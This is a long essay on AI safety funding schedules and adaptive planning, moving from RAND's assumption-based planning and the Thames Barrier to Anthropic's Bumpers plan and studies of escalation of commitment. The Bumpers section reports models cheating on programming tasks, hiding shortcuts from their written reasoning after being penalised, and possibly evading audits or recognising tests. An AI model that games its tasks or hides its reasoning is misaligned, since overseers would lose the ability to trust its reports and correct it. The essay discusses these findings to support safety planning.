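Revising a budget gains almost nothing when the probability of the short forecast has changed by less than ten percentage points, or even when it has moved from 40% to 60%. A funder can therefore adapt without rewriting its budget after every new model release. It can record the probabilities behind its present budget and revise the budget only when its view has moved far from them. If it compared each month only with the month before, it would miss a large change that came in small steps.

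### Is money worth anything after AGI?

A simpler model in Dickens (2021), *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, had earlier produced much slower schedules, with a highest rate about the same as Cook and Corlouer's lowest. In this model, the funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will come or how much research it will take to make it safe. If the funder has bought enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder spends the remaining money on other good things; otherwise, everyone dies. With a median AGI date around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. With a median only ten years away, it is 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that. With a median a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years.

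The most important assumption is the value of money after AGI. Dickens's funder benefits from whatever it has left, so spending on safety reduces that later benefit. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets nothing for leftover money, so it has no reason to keep any. In an earlier draft, Dickens also gave leftover money no value. The best schedule then spent a much larger share each decade, and in some conditions everything that remained.

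Dickens also assumes that a funder can turn any sum into research instantly, so money saved for thirty years can all be put to use in the last decade. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a late burst of spending achieves little, and influence gets more expensive every year. Despite the low spending rates, Dickens thought it more likely than not that funders were spending too slowly.

Cook and Dickens have both since moved towards faster giving. In a later forum comment, Cook guessed that capital will most likely not be useful after superintelligence, which supports more aggressive donating. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) presents a new model for one donor's own savings, which assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. A donor certain that the singularity was five years away would give 20% of the starting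 sum each year, and one certain that it was ten years away would give 10%. Someone evenly split between the two should give 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year. Under a full probability distribution with a median of seven years, the donor should give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. In 2021 a ten-year median had produced only 5% a year. The shorter timeline explains some of the difference, but the new assumption about money probably explains more.

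This model leaves out investment returns. A commenter thought it reasonable to expect returns of 50% to 100% a year from funds that bet on AI, which would favour waiting. Dickens replied that shares with very good returns over three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and preferred to assume a real return of 5%.

### What funders did in 2025 and 2026

The largest change is at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and was on track for more than $1 billion that year, over a quarter of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed the whole AI risk community had. Not all of this money will be spent in the year it is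 committed, because some grants cover several years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years.

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for its pace of spending. First, its leadership now thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, although it believes most of its grants would be worth making even under long timelines. One of its teams plans specifically for short timelines, while the others hedge across short and long ones. Second, it expects many new donors and wants to have organisations ready for their money. It argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Cook and Corlouer represent the same effect with exponents on spending in their equations.

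The main limit on Coefficient Giving's grants is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a member of its staff, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter who had helped another fund choose grants was puzzled, and named five organisations that could each use an extra $10 million. The reply was that good organisations can have funding gaps because they want other donors, because their next project falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because nobody has had time to look at them again.

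One gap in the calculated schedules is that Cook and Corlouer keep the returns to spending constant, although they note that funders in 2022 lacked vetting staff and projects that could grow. Before raising its spending to the calculated rate, a funder in that position should hire grantmakers and start new organisations, which raise the amount it can usefully spend later. Funders therefore hold back some of their money because they lack staff, and a plan that counts this money as a deliberate reserve would overstate how flexible they are.

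### Saving for the intelligence explosion

Cook and Corlouer treat AGI as the deadline for giving, but MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson see it as the start of the best time to give. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI. They think investments could grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI workers would remove the staff shortage that makes charities hard to expand today.

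Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that in a draft MacAskill suggested a large donor might give 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, prefers 30–50%. Counting from August 2026, when the reply appeared, MacAskill's figure is roughly 1.5% of the starting budget a year and Manifund's is 9–15%. Manifund's central argument is that other donors will get richer too, so waiting could shrink a donor's share of total funding. For example, a donor's $1 billion might be half of this year's funding. By the time it has grown tenfold, donors who already hold shares in AI companies will have grown richer at the same rate. As they begin to give, annual funding could reach $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion would be 1% of it. Manifund adds that new organisations need time to find out what works, and that people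 should use their money while they still have power.

A model with one funder cannot represent Manifund's argument about other donors. That argument is a reason to give sooner whatever return the donor expects, though it weakens if the new money goes to other causes. MacAskill and Davidson agree that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that the case for waiting might fail altogether if learning to give money away well takes real-world experience that AI labour cannot speed up. If AI workers can replace experienced staff, Cook's guess that late money buys very little research is a large underestimate. One of the replies to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* gives examples of work that has long lead times whichever side is right, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories.

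### Which inputs no longer fit

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and time, had $32.3 billion in capital. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the post appeared. Without his fortune, their method gives about $2.3 billion for AI risk, and the movement's past growth falls from around 20% a year to about 6%. In the model, slower growth and a smaller endowment both lower the best spending rate, though with slower growth alone it was still higher than funders' actual rate.

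Since then the potential capital has become far larger. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion, which is 28 times what the model assumed for AI risk. That figure should not go into the model unadjusted, because the promise covers charity in general. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) also reports that the company's filing describes the promise as voluntary and revocable. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The value of all these shares also depends on AI companies' share prices, whereas the model assumes smooth growth. A funder that expects to receive some of this money has a reason to spend its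 existing money faster, but should not sign commitments that depend on the pledges.

The median dates need adjusting too. In 2022, medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050 meant that AGI was eight, 18 or 28 years away, so the 2030 column now best fits a funder whose median is about 2034. Ord's median of 2038 is 12 years away, between the first two columns, where the best rates at medium difficulty are 30% and 12% a year.

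For a funder who expects AGI within two or three years, the table probably understates the best spending rate, even in its first column. Cook and Corlouer's probability curve starts at zero and stays low for the first few years, and they acknowledge, when discussing the alternative model, that giving those years more weight would raise spending at the start. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that funders choosing which timelines to plan for should weigh the probability of each one together with how much their money could achieve in it.

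## Planning with signposts and its record outside AI

Cook and Corlouer's model went out of date in less than three weeks because it relied on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. Every plan rests on assumptions like this, and planners often learn which ones mattered only after one has failed. RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, developed a way to look for the important ones in advance while advising the US Army around 1990. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, and the collapse of the Soviet empire had just made those trends a poor guide.

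### RAND's five steps

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for testing an existing plan. Planners list the plan's assumptions, pick out the ones that matter most and could fail, choose signposts for them, and decide what to do now to keep each assumption true and to prepare for its failure. Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the same steps for businesses and other organisations.

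An assumption here is any claim about the future that the plan depends on, even one that everyone in the organisation regards as fact. For a project called Army 21, the RAND team studied a draft of the Army's future fighting doctrine and agreed with its writers on a list of 23 assumptions. The writers had stated 15 of them, and the other eight were implicit, such as the assumption that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons.

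An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change of plan. The Army's assumption that it would fight alongside other countries' forces was not load-bearing, because it would have fought in much the same way without them. By contrast, the doctrine would be in serious trouble if the Army's long-range weapons stopped being effective. Dewar and colleagues give nine assumptions as examples and consider only the unstated ones arguably load-bearing.

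The planners then ask which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could break them within the period the plan covers. For Army 21, the team told 16 experts to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep and having to guess the Army's role. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, such as whether the United Nations had gained enough military strength to enforce its own sanctions. Each question revealed a change that an expert thought possible, and withholding recent news discouraged the experts from simply extrapolating from it. The sample was narrow, since everyone in it worked at RAND and almost half were serving officers. Dewar and colleagues think outsiders may be better at this step, although finding the assumptions takes people who know the organisation well.

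They also advise planners not to drop unlikely events too early. When the Army kept large forces in Europe, the disappearance of the Soviet threat would have seemed one of the less plausible reasons to bring them home.

A signpost should be clear and hard to fake. Some of the Army's assumptions had good ones. For example, a rival developing defences against American long-range weapons would probably demonstrate the technology some time before its forces had it, which would give the Army a rough schedule. Political assumptions were harder to monitor. In one imagined future, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's main peacekeeper, but even several UN missions would be weak evidence of that shift. The Army might also turn from foreign wars to domestic work in this future, but participants in a three-day workshop could not think of one event that would clearly signal the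 change.

Shaping actions are meant to keep an assumption true, or occasionally to make it fail when that would be better. Hedging actions prepare for its failure. Dewar's example is a driver who has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour now whether their car will be free that evening is a hedging action. The Army's main shaping action was to fund research to keep its long-range weapons ahead of countermeasures. To find hedging actions, the workshop participants designed an army for a world in which the United Nations kept the peace with other countries' troops. This army had a small combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for work at home, and a group of professional soldiers to train the reserve. The participants then asked which steps towards that army were worth taking at once.

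### Shell and the price of gas

The best-known success in the report comes from Royal Dutch/Shell, as told by the business strategist Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Prices depended partly on an informal agreement among European countries to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of their gas market. If relations with the Soviet Union improved, they might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas would push prices down.

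Shell's planners imagined how that could happen and looked for the people who would lead Soviet reform. They identified Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, and in 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. As hedges, Shell worked harder to cut the platform's cost and refused to buy oil fields or other oil companies at the high prices its competitors were paying. It also designed an oil-trading system, which usually takes years, and had it running by the time the oil price collapsed. Shell could then buy reserves at half the price of six months earlier.

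This is a success story chosen by someone who believed in the method, and it is unclear how often Shell prepared for things that never happened. Dewar and colleagues also had to presume that Shell carried out its planned response to Soviet reform, because Schwartz does not describe it. They accept that following one plan cannot prove a planning method's worth unless a competing plan runs alongside it. They call the method a success because planners found it useful, which is fairly weak evidence, since people can find an exercise useful without making better decisions.

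Dewar's book describes a more ambiguous case. In late 2000 the RAND team told a manufacturing company that all its plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. The head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. The team had used the method to find the right assumption, but too late for the company to do much about it.

The method also fails on plans that avoid hard choices. The RAND team learned almost nothing when it applied the method to an early list of everything the Army would buy with an unlimited budget, because the list covered nearly any future. The team expected better results once the Army had cut the list to fit a real budget. An AI safety funder whose strategy is a list of every worthwhile agenda would have the same problem, because the assumptions show up in what the funder has decided not to pay for.

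### Warning time and lead time

A signpost is useful only if there is still time to act when it appears. Warning time is the time between a sign becoming visible and the moment when action can no longer help. Lead time is the time between deciding to act and the action taking effect. Dewar and colleagues use these two measures to decide which actions belong in today's plan.

Planners can wait if they expect a warning that the assumption is failing and the warning time is longer than the lead time. If they expect no warning, they can still wait provided the action would work quickly enough after the assumption has failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now, even though the assumption may never fail. Shell's trading system belongs in this last group, because the company could not have built one in the weeks after a price collapse. So do defences against surprise weapons. Dewar and colleagues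 mention the anti-tank weapons that came as a surprise when the 1973 Arab-Israeli War began.

Hedging too early can also do harm. For example, someone who meets a wild animal should hold their ground and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. A planner may therefore have to prepare a hedge quietly, or wait to hedge until the shaping action is clearly failing.

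### Pathways and tipping points

In 2001, Warren Walker and other policy analysts proposed dynamic adaptive planning, which builds on these ideas. The planner adopts a basic policy at once, protects it with shaping and hedging actions, and gives each signpost a trigger and a prepared response. The response may be a small correction, a defence of the existing policy or, if the policy's basic assumptions have failed, a new plan. Assumption-based planning leaves more of these decisions to judgment. Both methods start from the failure of a particular assumption, whereas capability-based planning invests in abilities that would help against many different threats.

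Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who worked on Dutch water policy, added a way to plan several measures in sequence. Their dynamic adaptive policy pathways, published in 2013, start from each measure's tipping point, the condition under which it stops meeting its objective. A flood wall might be good enough until the sea has risen by 30 centimetres. The planners then draw a map, like a metro map, on which each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, with transfers to the measures that could replace it. The map shows which early choices keep many later ones open and which lead to a dead end. Because tipping points are defined as conditions, planners need forecasts only to estimate when those conditions will arrive.

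The trigger for the next measure has to come before the tipping point, because the next measure takes time to build:

trigger = tipping point − (rate of change × lead time)

Suppose the barrier that will replace the 30-centimetre wall has a lead time of 20 years. If the sea rises 6 millimetres a year, it will rise 12 centimetres in that time, so the town should start building when the rise reaches 18 centimetres. If the sea might speed up to 10 millimetres a year, the safe trigger is 10 centimetres. But if the town uses that trigger and the sea keeps rising at 6 millimetres a year, the barrier will be finished in year 37, about 13 years before it is needed. Buying the land and drawing up designs in advance could shorten the lead time. If they cut it to 10 years, the safe trigger moves up to 20 centimetres, and the town can wait until year 33 to start building.

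### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's plan, in use since 2012, is one of the longest-running of this type. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency's review of the plan's first ten years, describes a system of walls, embankments and gates that protects 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes. The most important part is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates across the river in east London. The agency, which manages flood risk in England, closes the gates when a high tide would otherwise spill over the walls upstream.

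The plan has two main thresholds. The first is that the Barrier and the walls downstream of it have to be high enough for a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. Rising seas make that tide higher, so the Agency will eventually have to replace or upgrade the Barrier, at a date that depends mainly on these rare storms. The second threshold is an average of 50 closures a year. Beyond that, engineers would have too little time for maintenance, and the Barrier might not close when London needed it. The Agency can reduce closures by raising the walls upstream so that ordinary high tides can safely pass, and the date for that work depends on everyday tides.

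The Agency checks ten indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten years. The indicators include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, Barrier closures, the number of people and properties at risk, wildlife habitat and public attitudes to flooding. The plan fixes how high the defences must be at each stage, and the reviews change only the dates, unless conditions have changed so much that the Agency should switch to a different pathway.

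The table compares the dates in the original plan with those in the 2023 update.

| Action | Date in the 2012 plan | Date in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Decide what will replace the present system | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Replace or upgrade the Barrier | 2070 | 2070 |

The dates did move, by as much as 15 years. But the review found no statistically significant increase in Barrier closures, the indicator closest to the limit of 50, since the Barrier opened in 1982. Closures vary widely from year to year. The Agency closed the Barrier more than five times in only eight of the years up to 2020, but 50 times in the winter of 2013 to 2014. Someone applying the limit to single years would have concluded that the upstream walls were already too low. The Agency told Carbon Brief at the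 time that the limit was an average over time, and closures soon fell back.

The Agency changed its estimate of the future. UK climate projections published in 2018 included a higher scenario, in which the sea at Southend rises 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and the Agency decided to plan for it. It also found that its starting figure for ordinary spring tides was too low. Both changes meant that closures would reach the limit sooner. Its starting figure for storm tides was too high, which on its own would have allowed a later date for the downstream walls. The plan worked here because people revised the model behind the trigger, whereas waiting for closures to rise would have left them much less time.

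The observed rise in sea level was close to the rise projected in the original plan, and Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) concludes that it gave no reason to change the 2070 date for the Barrier. By August 2026, however, senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers that the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times. Rosanes explains in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the gates have been closing more often than expected and the structure is wearing out faster.

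The 2021 review had given only partial warning of this. It reported that 97.5% of the walls and embankments met their target condition, down from 98.6% five years earlier, and that the network might be deteriorating faster than planned. But it rated the Barrier's machinery as highly reliable. The Agency was monitoring the water very carefully, but the earlier date seems to come mostly from wear.

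If the officials are right, the plan has a lead-time problem, because a decision in 2040 would leave only ten years before the earliest replacement date. The present Barrier began operating in 1982, 29 years after the 1953 North Sea flood that prompted it. Cost could also cause delay. The officials estimate that a new barrier would cost at least £20 billion, according to the engineering institution IET, while the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the whole programme up to 2100 at about £16.2 billion. The gap is large, though the two figures may not use the same prices. The Agency still has seven options for the end of the century, and keeping them all open until 2040 may now be too slow.

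### Why flooding is an easier test than AI

The Thames plan shows that a public body can keep watching the same indicators for more than a decade and change its dates without starting again. The plan's record so far is little evidence of whether it has made London safer. A storm tide of the size the Barrier must withstand had only about a 1.4% chance of arriving between 2012 and 2026, so London would probably not have flooded even under a much worse plan.

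Most of the conditions that helped the Agency are missing in AI safety. Tide gauges at Southend go back to 1911, and people who disagree about climate policy can still agree on how far the sea has risen. It rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, and by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. That is a large acceleration for sea level, but it still left decades to respond. The limit of 50 closures comes from engineers' knowledge of how much maintenance the gates need. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how capable or misaligned an AI system can be before a particular safeguard stops working.

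The Agency's timetable would not suit AI strategy either. A funder who reviewed the inputs to its spending schedule in 2022 and then waited five years, as the Agency does, would still be using Cook and Corlouer's figures today. The Agency also collects and publishes its own data, while outsiders see little of AI companies' data.

Finally, the sea does not react to being measured. Dewar and colleagues were concerned about enemies who send false signals, and AI developers may face something similar. Models have become better at recognising tests, and training that uses a test's results can change what the test detects. These differences make signposts harder to use in AI safety, but signposts are still needed because AI developers' plans also have load-bearing assumptions, and someone has to find out when those fail.

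### A worked example with Anthropic's Bumpers plan

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is a good plan to test in this way because its author, who leads work on testing models for misalignment, is open about what it depends on. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. The plan covers early AGI systems with abilities around the level of human experts, and it does not require a deep understanding of how to align them.

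Anthropic would train a model and then audit it in many ways, including testing its behaviour under pressure and examining its internal workings. If researchers found a warning sign, they would look for the likely cause, go back to an earlier point in training, change something and try again. They would repeat this until the warning signs stopped, then release the model with continued monitoring. The central hypothesis is that this will take fairly few attempts, and that a model which ends up with no warning signs is very likely to be aligned.

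The plan covers perhaps the next few years. In 2025 the author thought models able to automate much of AI research were plausibly a couple of years away. The table lists five load-bearing assumptions, how each could fail in that time, and a signpost for each.

| Load-bearing assumption | How it could fail | Signpost |
|---|---|---|
| At least one audit will catch a dangerously misaligned model before it does lasting harm | A model hides its aims from every audit | Researchers deliberately build a misaligned model, and it passes all the audits |
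| The audits do not all have the same weakness | A model that can recognise tests defeats several audits at once | Studies of the model's internal workings show it planning how to evade several behavioural tests |
| Retraining removes misalignment and does not merely hide it | Each new attempt favours models that the audits miss | A new audit, never used in earlier rounds, finds problems that the old ones no longer find |
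| Models remain close to human-expert level | A model becomes much better than people at reasoning about AI safety | The model outperforms the company's best safety researchers at designing and defeating audits |
| The company has time to go back and retrain | Competition makes delay too costly | The company releases a model with a known warning sign before finishing the repair |

The first signpost comes from Anthropic's proposal that researchers who know every audit should try to build a model that can beat them. The result would be informative mainly if they succeeded, because if they failed, there could still be many other kinds of misaligned model they had not thought of. The second signpost is one of Anthropic's own examples of evidence that would cast doubt on the whole set of audits.

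Some of these signposts are ambiguous, as the Army's political ones were. Audits of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found the model cheating on programming tasks. Anthropic reduced the problem and released the model, which still took some shortcuts, because it judged the release worthwhile overall. That might count as a small case of the fifth signpost, or as a reasonable decision about a minor fault. The plan's trigger for giving up is also vague. Anthropic would change plans if it was "repeatedly failing in consistent ways", but does not say how many failures that means. The author thinks thousands of attempts might be safe with an excellent set of audits, while a handful could be too many with only two or three audits. A number agreed in advance would make the trigger easier to apply, as with the capability thresholds in companies' safety policies.

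### What happens when training penalises written reasoning

Researchers already had some evidence against the third assumption when Anthropic wrote the plan. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic expected this text to make several audits more effective, to the limited extent that it reflects how the model reaches its answers. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, and found that it kept cheating but hid it. The Bumpers plan cites their paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). In October 2026 Google described a similar result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning.

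Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer watching only the written reasoning would have seen a great improvement, even though the reasoning had become a much worse guide to the model's behaviour. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

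Both findings are direct evidence that training against a sign of misbehaviour can remove the sign more effectively than the misbehaviour. However, Google's figures come from one accident in one training run, and taking shortcuts is very different from plotting against the developer. Google also noticed the change, so some other check was still working, and Anthropic's plan is based on having several kinds of check. Google had not intended its penalty to cover the reasoning, so a policy against penalising written reasoning is not enough to keep the assumption true. The company also has to verify that its training systems follow the policy.

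That suggests a shaping action. Anthropic could automatically check in every training run that no reward or penalty depends on the model's written reasoning, and keep at least one audit entirely out of the retraining loop. That audit would also provide the third signpost. The author similarly suggests introducing new audits late in the process if many attempts have been necessary.

A hedging action would prepare for a misaligned model that passes every audit. Researchers on AI control already work on this by designing limits and monitoring outside the model, so that even a misaligned model has little opportunity to do serious harm. For example, a company could let a model write code for its safety research but require a weaker, more trusted model or a person to check the code before it runs. The Bumpers plan includes some safeguards of this kind, but its author considers applying them selectively,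 depending on what the audits find.

RAND's questions about warning time suggest building these limits now, as a hedge. If the audits fail, the company gets no warning, since the audits were supposed to provide it. The company also probably couldn't design, test and install the limits quickly enough after discovering that a model had been deceiving it. The drawback is that safety researchers would work more slowly with their best tools, which the author considers a serious loss if the model turns out to be aligned.

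RAND's method is weakest at the next stage. Five assumptions can fail in 31 combinations. Because examining them all would take too long, Dewar and colleagues advise planners to study each failure separately, except where a combination clearly needs special attention. In the Bumpers plan, one cause could break most of the assumptions together. A sudden jump in capability would make a model better at hiding its aims, better at recognising tests and more likely to exceed human-expert level, while giving competitors more reason to hurry. The most important scenario to prepare for is therefore one in which the audits and capability limits fail and the time for retraining runs out, all within the same few months.

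## Experiments on keeping options open and on stopping rules set in advance

The Thames plan and Anthropic's Bumpers plan both depend on people acting when a signpost changes. Researchers have studied two habits that get in the way. People may give up too much to keep a choice available, and they may stay with a failing course after getting bad news. The first habit might lead a funder to keep a little money in every agenda, and the second might lead them to go on funding an agenda that has stopped producing results.

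### The door game

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Each click inside a room paid a few cents, drawn at random. Players had 100 clicks, and moving to another room used one. The doors stayed open throughout for some players, while for the others every click shrank the two unused doors by a fifteenth of their original width, so a room ignored for 15 clicks disappeared for good. One click on a shrinking door restored it.

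In the first experiment, with 157 people, all three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click, so the best plan was to pick a room and stay there. Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms an average of 16.7 times, against 7.5 for the others. They earned 14% less than the best plan would have, while the others earned 8% less. Some of this switching was reasonable, since players had to visit the rooms to learn what each one paid. But this information is of little use near the end of the game, and in the last ten clicks the players whose doors could vanish still switched more (1.3 times against 0.75).

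The second experiment addressed this by telling some players that all three rooms had the same average payoff. The option to switch between such rooms is worth nothing to someone who only wants money. The threat of losing a door still made people switch more, whatever they knew about the payoffs. Across the experiment, which used a shorter game of 50 clicks, players with permanent doors stopped visiting their least favoured room after about 10 clicks, and players with shrinking doors stopped after about 27. Some players with shrinking doors entered a room, clicked once and went back, spending three clicks on one observation that could teach them almost nothing. The closest equivalent in AI safety may be a grant that keeps a team going but is too small to show whether its agenda works.

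Charging for each switch did not remove the effect, but this test was weaker than Shin and Ariely suggest. They charged 3 cents on top of the lost click and describe this as doubling the cost of switching. The average click in that experiment was worth 10 cents, according to their payoff table, so the fee raised the cost by only about 30%.

The last experiment tested why people keep options open. Some players could reopen a vanished door at no charge, so they lost nothing by letting it close. They still switched doors 10.4 times on average, compared with 12.8 for players whose doors vanished for good and 6.1 for players whose doors never shrank. Shin and Ariely conclude that players kept doors open mainly because they disliked seeing an option disappear, and less because they wanted flexibility later.

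Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, repeated the game with 63 students and found the same effect, with 8.9 switches when rooms could close and 5.5 when they could not. They then changed only what the students believed, presenting the game as a visit to several casinos and falsely saying that one casino's machines paid less the longer someone played and another's paid more. Students switched much more when they expected their current machine to run down, and the threat of closure then had a larger effect. When they expected it to improve, they mostly stayed put. Neth and colleagues argue that keeping alternatives available makes sense when the current option may run out. They also cite a 2009 experiment by Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, in which people gave up poor options more readily when the differences between options were easier to see.

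Research teams get better with practice, which favours staying with an agenda, but they use up the easy ideas, which favours having another agenda to move to. It is also hard to tell which agendas are better, and people seem to give up too much to keep options open in that situation. I would not read much into the amounts, however. In the first experiment, the threat of closure cost players about six percentage points of their earnings, in a game where one click restored a door. A funder that lets a research team break up may need years to rebuild it, so paying something to keep the team together can be right. A funder can check its motives by writing down what it expects to learn from each small grant and what result would lead it to stop.

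### Staying with a failing course

Psychologists call the opposite habit escalation of commitment. In Staw's founding experiment, published in 1976, people put more money into a failing course of action when they had chosen it themselves. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, describes the first attempt to compare remedies, which Simonson and Staw published in 1992. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested five more remedies with senior executives deciding whether to drop a failing new product. Liang (2021) gave a similar case to business students in *The goal is attainable*. The table shows how the main techniques changed people's willingness to continue.

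| Technique | Simonson and Staw | Boulding and colleagues | Liang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out the pros and cons of each choice | Not reduced | Not tested | Not tested |
| Better information, such as other uses for the money | Not tested | Little reduction | Not tested |
| A minimum target that the decision maker sets in advance | Reduced | Little reduction | Not tested |
| A minimum target that someone else sets in advance | Not tested | Reduced | Increased, after a near miss |
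| A new person to make the second decision | Not tested | Reduced slightly more | Reduced, but only without a target |
| Judging people on how they reach the decision | Reduced | Not tested | Not tested |
| Judging people on how the first decision turns out | Increased | Not tested | Not tested |
| Easing the pressure to justify the first decision | Reduced | Not tested | Not tested |

The executives' results are the most relevant to AI companies, which mostly write their own triggers. Rules set by others worked much better than rules the executives set for themselves, which did little. None of the five techniques removed the bias completely. However, Simonson and Staw found that self-set targets helped, so the evidence on them is mixed.

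Liang's experiments show how a fixed rule can fail. In one, 128 students decided whether a car-valve company should continue a new product, which some had approved themselves and others had taken over after its launch. Some were also told that the product had to hold at least 25% of the market. After two years it held 23.75%, and 73% of the students given this rule chose to continue, compared with 51% of the others. In a second experiment, with a 10% minimum and an actual share of 9.5%, the figures were 60% and 43%, a less certain difference. Liang's explanation is that the minimum became a goal in itself, so a product that had just missed it seemed close to success.

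The rule also cancelled most of the benefit of a fresh decision maker. Without it, 36% of the newcomers continued, compared with 67% of the students who had launched the product. With it, 69% of the newcomers continued. Liang tested only near misses, and the students were free to ignore the rule, so the result doesn't count against enforced rules. Liang still recommends stopping rules. For AI triggers, the results suggest stating in advance that a narrow crossing counts as a crossing, and naming someone other than the project's leaders to apply the rule.

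### How well the escalation findings have held up

Several attempts to repeat this work have failed. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's study. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran two experiments in 2021, the second with more participants and a stronger treatment, and found that it made no difference whether people were judged on their process or their results. They did not test minimum targets.

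Staw's original effect is also in some doubt. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports no sign of it among 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Safranek and colleagues had found little of the effect in seven comparisons involving advertising and product design. However, Liang cites a 2012 meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which concluded that the need to justify past decisions was a strong cause of escalation. It also found that students and professionals escalate about equally, so the use of students may not be the main weakness. A meta-analysis does inherit any bias in what journals chose to publish.

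My impression is that people do sometimes stay with failing projects too long, but less reliably than the early papers implied, and that pride may have little to do with it. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) separated managers' involvement in the decision to launch a product from their early opinion of it. Optimism explained the persistence, and managers who had taken no part in the launch decision could also persist too long. They interpreted bad news about particular facts, such as market share, in light of their first general impression. A new decision maker who inherits the old team's optimism may therefore do no better. Someone reviewing a safety agenda could estimate its prospects from the results before reading the original case for it.

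Two other studies suggest that the way information is presented can also help. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented projects as real options, in which the plan includes a later choice to continue or stop. Participants then took later bad news more seriously and escalated less, even when the same person made both decisions. Pala and colleagues instead gave help along with the bad news. Students who had already backed a supermarket strategy learned that it was doing badly and could then invest up to €1 million in it. Those given no help invested €624,000 on average, those given a list of factors to monitor invested €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affected each other invested €433,000. The overall difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

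Most of these studies used invented companies, and the researchers wrote the cases so that stopping was the right answer. Dunegan's work in a real organisation gave only conditional support for separating the two decisions. In AI safety, nobody can look up whether an agenda is failing or only slow, and research that needs several stages can look bad for years. The experiments offer some guidance on how to get people to follow a stopping rule, but very little on where to set the threshold.

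### Repeated looks in medical trials

Medical researchers have worked out in more detail where to set the stopping threshold. They often check a trial's results before it ends, because continuing could expose patients to a harmful treatment or deny them a good one. An independent committee usually examines the data and applies a rule written before the trial began. This combines the two techniques that worked best with the executives.

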